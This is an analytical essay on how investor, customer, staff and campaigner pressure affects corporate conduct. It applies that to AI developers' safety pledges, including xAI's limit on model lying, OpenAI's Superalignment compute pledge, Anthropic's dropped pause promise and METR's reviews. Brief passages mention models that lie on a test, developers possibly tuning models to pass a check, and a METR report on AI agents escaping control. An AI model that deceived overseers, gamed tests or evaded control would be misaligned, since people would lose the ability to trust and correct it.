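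An extra 6.2 tons is only about 0.5% of what the average company in the dirtiest fifth emits. Hartzmark and Shue studied changes in the cost of capital from all causes, and companies may respond differently when they know investors are punishing them for pollution. They measured emissions per dollar of revenue, so a company that shrinks for lack of money can still pollute less in total. And if ethical investors raise the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, the dirtiest companies would emit about 0.03 tons more per $1 million of revenue, so divestment on its present scale seems to have very little effect in either direction.

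Safety research resembles the clean project, because it costs money now and may pay off years later, if at all. A developer short of cash might cut safety research before work on its next product. But it could also afford less computing power and might build a less dangerous model, so the net effect on risk is unclear.

Withholding money can work when few others can supply it. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that stopped lending to coal companies. These companies found few other lenders, and those that had relied on such banks were more likely to close power plants. Coal companies borrow mostly from banks that know their business well, and a new lender can't easily replace that knowledge. An early estimate was that the policies had prevented about a gigaton of emissions, but the published article lowered this to 0.62 gigatons. Some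 banks may have left the companies with the worst prospects, whose plants would have closed anyway, which would make the policies look more effective than they were.

AI developers sell shares to many eager investors, so they are much more like the companies in Berk and van Binsbergen's data than coal companies are. Suppliers of chips and data centres are fewer than investors and harder to replace, so a developer would struggle to go elsewhere if they set safety conditions. However, these suppliers also profit when the developer grows.

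Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that ethical investors should fund useful projects that would otherwise lose money, or buy enough shares to change the outcome of shareholder votes. A donor who pays for safety research that no company would fund is following the first suggestion. Buying enough votes has become very expensive at companies worth a trillion dollars, and is impossible at those whose founders won't sell control.

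### Private requests from shareholders

Shareholders can also ask a company directly to change. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) uses a large asset manager's records of its letters, calls and meetings with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The records covered 2,152 sequences of requests, each about a single issue. The manager recorded a success when the company made the change, which happened 18% of the time, after an average of almost a year and a half. In a later summary, Karakaş (2015) gave a success rate of 24% for requests about how the company was run, such as executive pay, and 13% for environmental and social requests.

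The manager owned on average only 0.1% of each company, and owning more did not noticeably improve its chances of success. Reputation mattered more, as large companies that advertised heavily agreed to its requests more often. So did companies that had plenty of cash or had already agreed to an earlier request. The manager also did better when it worked with other investors or campaigners.

The companies that agreed to change therefore seem to have been those that could do so most cheaply and had the most to gain. Their shares also beat the market by 7.1% over the following year, while those of companies that refused did not. Karakaş sees this as a sign that good practice pays. It may also mean that executives accept requests that suit them and refuse the rest.

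The records also can't show how many companies would have changed without being asked. The manager wrote the records itself, and nearly half of its first requests came within a week after news about the company. In one case, it asked a technology company to improve its environmental record after Greenpeace had made a similar demand. When the company adopted a recycling plan, the manager recorded a success, though the company may have been responding to Greenpeace. The 18% could also be too low, because some requests made shortly before the records ended in 2009 may have succeeded later.

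Frontier developers are large and care about their reputations, which should make them easier to pressure. But Dimson and colleagues found that companies that spent heavily on research and equipment gave way less often, and few companies in history have spent more on either than AI developers.

The share of formal environmental and social shareholder proposals that won a majority in the United States rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021. Broccardo and her co-authors also cite a study of factory-level data in which companies that received environmental proposals later cut toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions.

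### Boycotts and what companies concede

Boycotts win concessions more often than their effect on sales would suggest. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts gain some concession. One of those studies, by Monroe Friedman, found that 24 of 90 boycotts at least partly succeeded. According to Scholars Strategy Network, King's 2008 study found that 25% of boycotted companies conceded, mostly those whose reputations had already declined and those facing a lot of hostile coverage.

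Customers, by contrast, rarely change their habits. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research in *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales, and that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. One study did find that American sales of French wine fell by 26% during a boycott over France's opposition to the Iraq war, although another disputed this.

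In King's data on American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more media coverage but did not lower the target's share price. Continuing coverage did lower the price further, so publicity may still hurt a company financially eventually.

These success rates cover boycotts prominent enough for newspapers to report, so they probably exaggerate the prospects of an obscure one. They also include small concessions as successes. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses, a real but minor change for a company of that size. Nobody knows how often a boycott could make a company give up its most important product, which is closer to what some AI campaigners want.

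Companies can also respond without conceding anything. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it found indecent. After two months the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King call such statements prosocial claims, and argue that they protect a company's image by diluting the criticism instead of answering it. An AI company facing protests about catastrophic risk could similarly announce a programme for schools or a grant to a hospital.

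Small concessions can still lead to larger changes. King and his co-authors followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009, and Kellogg Insight reports that the ones activists targeted most often were the most likely to make first responses that led to wider reform. A company might start by publishing a social responsibility report or forming a board committee, which gives later critics someone to talk to. Activists didn't choose their targets at random, though, and the largest and most visible companies would probably have created such committees sooner anyway. In 2017, King suggested that companies might do best to "wait it out", because boycotts had become so common that the public soon moved on to the next one.

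### Pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens

Animal welfare campaigns are a good test of whether companies keep promises made under pressure, because a company either still buys eggs from caged hens or it doesn't. Around 2015 and 2016, campaigners persuaded many of the largest American restaurant and grocery chains to promise to stop buying these eggs, usually by 2025. McDonald's, which made its promise in 2015, announced in early 2024 that all the eggs it used in the United States were cage-free.

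The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that run these campaigns around the world, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023, a high rate for promises that no court could enforce. But the alliance relies largely on what companies report, and it has an interest in showing that its campaigns work. The figure also leaves out the many American pledges that were not yet due. Companies that chose early deadlines probably expected the change to be easy, so companies may fulfill fewer of the later pledges. The grocery chain Kroger, for example, replaced its goal of 100% by 2025 with about 70% by 2030.

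Hens can be counted more reliably than pledges. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. Some of that increase came from laws such as California's ban on selling eggs from caged hens, which took effect in 2022 and applied to sellers whether or not they had made a pledge. The pledges may have made such laws easier to pass, since a company that has already agreed to pay for better eggs has less reason to fight a law that makes its rivals pay too.

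The egg campaigners could ask every chain for the same simple change, return to those that fell behind and point to competitors that had kept their word. The change added only a few cents to the cost of an egg. A promise by an AI developer to stop training when its models become too dangerous lacks most of these advantages. The developer usually decides what counts as too dangerous, outsiders can't easily check, and keeping the promise could make it lose its lead. Asking for narrower promises, such as a fixed period of outside testing before each release, would be closer to what worked with eggs.

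### Research that companies pay for

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects research, because drug companies and public bodies pay for many similar trials. In 2017 Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published a review by Andreas Lundh and his co-authors that combined 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would.

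The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual measures of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving bad results unpublished.

Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work, in which case some of the gap reflects good judgement rather than bias. The review can't separate the two because sponsors weren't randomly assigned to trials. But it also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less well, which skill at picking drugs would not explain.

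A safety group that takes an AI developer's money could likewise run every test correctly and still be too lenient, by choosing tests the model will probably pass or describing a worrying result in reassuring terms. Readers who check only whether the tests were run correctly would miss both problems. The group could reduce this risk by publishing its choice of tests before it sees the model, as medical researchers do when they register trials, and by promising to release the results whatever they are.

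### Gifts to charities and advice to regulators

Companies also give to charities that have nothing to do with testing their products. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), by Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors, examined such gifts from the foundations of large American companies. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When the member left Congress, the giving fell for a while. The companies' openly political donations followed the same pattern.

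"Tax-Exempt Lobbying: Corporate Philanthropy as a Tool for Political Influence" estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated. That was about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees, which donate to candidates, gave each year. The estimate is indirect because foundations don't record political motives for their grants. Still, generosity doesn't easily explain the timing of the grants, since a district doesn't become needier when its representative changes committees.

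*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a later paper by Bertrand and colleagues, is closer to the problem of funding dependence. It examines public comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 on rules proposed by American agencies. Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's grantees had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

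One objection is that companies give to groups that already share their views, and may do so just when they know a rule is coming. The money would then help those groups speak without changing their minds. Regulators would still be misled if they read similar letters from a company and a charity as independent opinions when the company funds the charity.

AI safety groups advise governments on laws that would bind AI developers, and those developers' founders and staff may fund the groups. A group could sincerely support a developer's position and still give officials the false impression that an independent party agrees with the developer. If groups disclosed their grants in every submission, officials could take the funding into account.

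### Tobacco money and technology money

Critics of industry funding often cite the tobacco companies. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies published a statement in hundreds of American newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. The body they set up to do this, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. Much of the money funded respectable research by well-regarded scientists, often on the general biology of cancer rather than on cigarettes. This let the companies claim that whether smoking caused cancer was still an open question long after most experts considered it settled. Internal documents released in lawsuits showed that the industry's lawyers had helped choose some of the projects. A 1998 legal settlement with American states shut the council down.

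In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75. The gap remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the articles' quality, but here too the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Whether the industry changed scientists' minds or only helped the doubters reach more people, the public saw more disagreement among experts than there really was.

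Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla applied the comparison to AI in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They found that 58% of the AI professors they studied at four leading North American universities had received money from large technology companies. This figure shows how common the ties are but does not measure their effect. The Abdallas did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and a professor who once held a company fellowship has a much weaker tie than one whose whole laboratory depends on the company. Unfunded professors would be hard to find for such a comparison if most of the best-known ones have taken the money.

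The tobacco comparison is unfair to AI developers in one way, because tobacco companies denied a danger that their own scientists recognised, whereas several AI companies advertise the danger of their products. The comparison does fit the choice of research subjects. The tobacco council could pay for excellent cancer research that did not examine cigarettes. Similarly, an AI developer could pay for excellent research on making models behave while nobody with a comparable budget asked whether anyone should build the next model. This could happen without any researcher being dishonest. A funder could avoid it by supporting research that might conclude against the whole enterprise, though few companies have ever paid for that.

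### A few companies and little time

A success rate from hundreds of companies is a poor guide to how half a dozen will respond. In Karakaş's summary, 13% of environmental and social requests succeeded. If five AI developers each had a 13% chance of agreeing to a request and decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 50%, but the chance that all five would agree would be roughly one in 27,000. Private requests might therefore produce a good example without ever producing an industry-wide standard. In practice developers watch one another, so once two or three had agreed, the others might follow, as the food chains did with eggs, or they might use the opportunity to get ahead.

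Pressure on AI developers also has less time to work. The asset manager's successful requests took about 17 months on average, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. The food chains had up to ten years to change their suppliers, and a pledge kept two years late still spared a great many hens.

In most of these industries, pressure could also come after the harm. Boycotts worked best against companies whose reputations had already suffered, and the tobacco companies gave up their research council only after decades of deaths and lawsuits. For this to work with AI, an accident would have to be bad enough to damage a developer's reputation but small enough that people could still respond.

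## Measurements of AI companies' safety work and promises

Frontier developers have had far less time than oil companies or food chains to show how they respond to pressure, but they have made many public promises about safety. Outsiders can compare some of those promises with what the companies did. It is harder to find out how much the companies invest in safety.

### Papers, people and money

Publications are the easiest part of a company's safety work to count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a language model to judge from titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke suggested that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally,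 despite Anthropic's reputation as the safety company.

The count has serious problems, several of which Finke admitted. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and a blog post may represent a week's work or a year's. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* added that the count missed a separate website where Anthropic puts much of its safety research. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

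The biggest problem is that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects. It publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capabilities projects, so 75% of its published research is about safety. The next year it publishes 15 more capabilities projects to advertise a coding product, and the share falls to 43%, even though safety still makes up 20% of its projects. Finke thought something like this might explain the decline in Anthropic's share.

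Counting people avoids that problem. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She described investment in safety jobs as a rounding error compared with spending on more powerful systems. Her estimate is rough and depends on which jobs count as safety work.

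Headcounts can also change quickly. Nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Headcount also matters less as AI does more of the work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude wrote a large majority of the code in its production software, according to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026). A small safety team with plenty of computing power might now achieve more than a large one without it.

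Safety spending is also hard to measure from company accounts. American accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not oblige it to spend any particular amount on safety. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

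A company's spending on safety is hard to measure because a lot of safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions is safer and sells better, and good security protects a model from both terrorists and competitors. If a developer spends 5% of its research budget on safety questions with no commercial use, such as whether a future model might deceive its overseers, and another 20% on work that serves both purposes, the company can say it spends 25% on safety and a critic can say 5% without either of them lying. Sacrifices for safety, such as giving up a sale or a month's lead over competitors, are better evidence than spending of how much a company cares about it. Promises are useful because some of them commit a company to such sacrifices.

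### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models, protect them from theft and report what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company using evidence from its public documents. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

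OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

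A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with excellent security might have good reason not to disclose it. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, although half of the 16 made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from detection. The commitments were also vague, and the evidence stops at the end of 2024.

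The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Two months seems too short to explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. Similarly, the companies that could comply most cheaply with investors' private requests were the most likely to agree to them.

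### Records kept by campaigners

Two groups that also campaign on AI keep more recent records. The Midas Project tracks changes to developers' safety policies and what it considers breaches of them. Gallagher describes several of the project's cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a policy that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later general model lied 49% of the time, just within the limit. The rule may have started to work, or xAI may have learned to get a model past that particular test.

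OpenAI's case depends more on interpretation. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its policy seemed to require safeguards in case such a model pursued aims of its own. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

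Google had promised new tests whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. That same month, it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had done more tests before the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If she is right, the public got the model before its safety documents, though Google may well have tested it.

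The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list can't show how often companies keep their promises. But readers can check most of these cases against the companies' own documents. In all three cases, the company decided whether its own rule applied, and no outside body could overrule it before the release.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), independent experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company got above a D+ in "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, and six of the nine failed.

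The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The overall scores of the top three companies still rose.

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
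| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

The 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so small differences in scores mean little. But a company can evidently drop one of its most important promises without falling in the ranking if it improves elsewhere. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use. The institute wants limits on advanced AI, and it chooses what the experts grade, though it doesn't assign the grades.

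### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The promise was unusually good because it committed a scarce resource that OpenAI's product teams also wanted.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never fulfilled the pledge, and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips even though it was using far less than its promised share of computing power. OODA Loop also reported frequent refusals, and said they helped push several members to resign, including co-lead Jan Leike. A *New Yorker* investigation later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according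 to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI disputes that its pledge was to the Superalignment team. In a 2024 letter, it described the pledge as one to AI safety. On that reading, work by other teams would count toward the pledge, and disbanding one team would not break it.

The size of the pledge is just as unclear. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI did not define how to measure computing power or say who would verify the amount. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of chips in July 2023 and 300 a year later. A fifth of all its chips would then be 60 units, while a fifth of the original chips would be 20 units, or about 7% of the new total. If OpenAI meant a fifth of one year's use of the original chips, spread over four years, it promised 5 units a year, or 1.7%. On that last reading, a team with 1% to 2% would have received roughly what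 OpenAI promised, although few people who heard "20%" would have expected so little.

The refusals are therefore stronger evidence against OpenAI than the percentage. A company that intended to meet even a modest version of the pledge had little reason to keep turning down a team that asked for much less than the headline percentage. But the evidence comes mainly from people on one side of a bitter dispute, and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the question.

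### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its responsible scaling policy, the frontier safety policy that rivals copied after 2023, Anthropic originally promised to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous ability. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing if it cannot meet its own safety standards.

The company's leaders gave two main reasons. Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that if finding a dangerous ability would force a ruinous pause, the staff who test for it are under enormous pressure to conclude that the model lacks it. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

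Karnofsky's argument is serious, because a promise that distorts the tests could leave everyone less safe than no promise. But Anthropic could instead have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the line. Removing the pause makes it easier for staff to report a dangerous ability honestly, but it also greatly reduces what Anthropic has to do in response.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and chip suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate rules that cut their returns.

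Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law did not stop the company from changing its voluntary safety policy. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic could drop them without breaking the law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

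Since then, Anthropic has held that a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. In July 2026, Dario Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta when it came out, according to *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). In September, Amodei again publicly called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as taking the same position.

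This is how a company reasons in an economic model if it will wait if and only if its rivals do. The reasoning may be sincere, and more than a thousand signatures from people in the industry could make it easier for a government to act. But the new promise is also much easier to keep, because Anthropic can't break it until its rivals agree to slow down, whereas it could have broken the old one alone. Nobody has settled which rivals have to agree, or whether one Chinese developer that was several months behind could block a slowdown by refusing.

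OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026 and remained among the leaders, so competition doesn't rule out every pause. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, while Anthropic's old policy could have required it to stop for as long as it took to make a model safe.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has seen unpublished evidence from Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not justify this conclusion, but agreed with it largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

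Readers of the public report could have questioned the survey but had no way to discover the miscounted answer. METR's corrections had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version that METR read was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public wording was therefore defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

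The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic's decision, though Anthropic might have reached it anyway.

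The August report also shows that a company can disclose an embarrassing failure without outside pressure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic revealed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but nobody outside would have known if it had stayed silent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so when it came out.

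METR's most detailed look inside Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from August to October. METR estimated how fast the company was improving its models compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and hiring, but neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

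| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check. AP (2026) omitted this qualification and reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

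The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and METR had the right to say so. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admitted that readers therefore had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

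The most worrying finding is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outside researchers who think a shortage of chips or good ideas will slow progress can't see why METR disagreed with them.

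Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would make the race more dangerous, but a company protecting its profits would say the same thing. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

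METR had less trouble with redactions earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The report examined whether AI agents might escape their developers' control, and evidence about that is probably less useful to competitors than evidence about how to speed up research. If so, outside evaluators will find it hardest to publish their evidence about speeding up research, which Anthropic's business plan depends on. A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full version and confirm METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors.

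### Competition, changed beliefs or bad faith

Developers may weaken their promises because competition makes them too hard to keep, because their leaders have learned something, or because they never meant to keep them. The evidence supports each explanation in some cases but rarely rules out the other two.

Anthropic's leaders mostly blame competition, and economic models of AI races also predict that companies will neglect safety when rivals might overtake them. In the White House scores, every company met the commitment to describe its models' abilities, but few showed that they had met the more demanding ones. This pattern seems to fit the competition explanation, but it would also fit companies that had signed for the publicity.

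Changed beliefs could reasonably explain part of what Karnofsky described. He helped write a rule, saw how it affected people's judgement and decided it was a bad one. OpenAI may likewise have learned that it couldn't measure an ability its own safeguards depended on. But if honest learning were the main cause, some developers should have discovered that their rules on pausing were too weak. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that four leading companies had all moved toward weaker rules.

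The best evidence that a company made a promise in bad faith is how soon it broke it. xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit one week after publishing the limit, which left little time for competition or its leaders' beliefs to change. OpenAI began refusing the Superalignment team's requests within months of its pledge. But a chief executive can make a promise sincerely and then leave it to managers who are short of chips and have a product to launch. Documents from the time of the promise would best show which happened. If OpenAI drew up a plan in July 2023 to set aside a fifth of its chips, it probably meant what it said. Campaigners have no power to demand such a plan, though a court or a regulator could.

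Anthropic's thin framework under SB 53 is weak evidence of bad faith. Although the law also applied to Anthropic's competitors, it lets each developer write its own framework, so a strict one would have bound only Anthropic. A bill that required every American developer to follow the same rule on pausing would be a better test. If a company had dropped its promise only because it feared its American rivals, it would have little reason to oppose the bill, though it could still object that Chinese developers would not have to stop.

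## Cases of pressure from staff, boards and trusts

Employees and directors can get information before a company publishes it, and they control things the company needs. Engineers can leave for other employers, and a board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but agreed to reinstate him within five days. A group of former employees got more from OpenAI the following year by asking for much less.

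### OpenAI's board against its staff

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used their legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Within three days, nearly everyone whose help the directors needed had turned against them. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although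 he had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

The directors had wanted a different chief executive, but they hadn't publicly asked for any specific safety changes. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the speed of development. Both accounts could be true, since directors can't oversee a company, including its safety work, if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them.

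Most of the staff may have signed for reasons other than the large amount of money they had at stake. Many liked Altman, and some felt pressure from colleagues. The directors also never showed them any evidence against him, and specific evidence might have split them.

Microsoft's offer probably did the board the most damage. It made the employees' threat credible, because they could leave without losing their salaries or their research. It also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse. Toner had reportedly told executives that even this could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. But after the offer, many of OpenAI's employees could have kept building the same kind of models at Microsoft.

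Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the departed directors, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. In their case, the pressure came from employees as much as from investors. The board would have been much harder to overturn if the staff had agreed with it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

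The former employees wanted to keep their shares and be free to speak. They could no longer threaten to quit, but they could embarrass the company. The day after Piper's first article, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the clause that allowed it. Piper then published company documents that contained such a clause and had Altman's signature on them. Six days after her first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that they would keep their shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

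OpenAI may have had other reasons to give way. Altman said the company had already been rewriting its exit paperwork for about a month. The clause might not have survived in court. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, had resigned that week, so OpenAI had to reassure the researchers who remained. But the reversal came a day after the documents appeared, so publicity probably at least sped it up.

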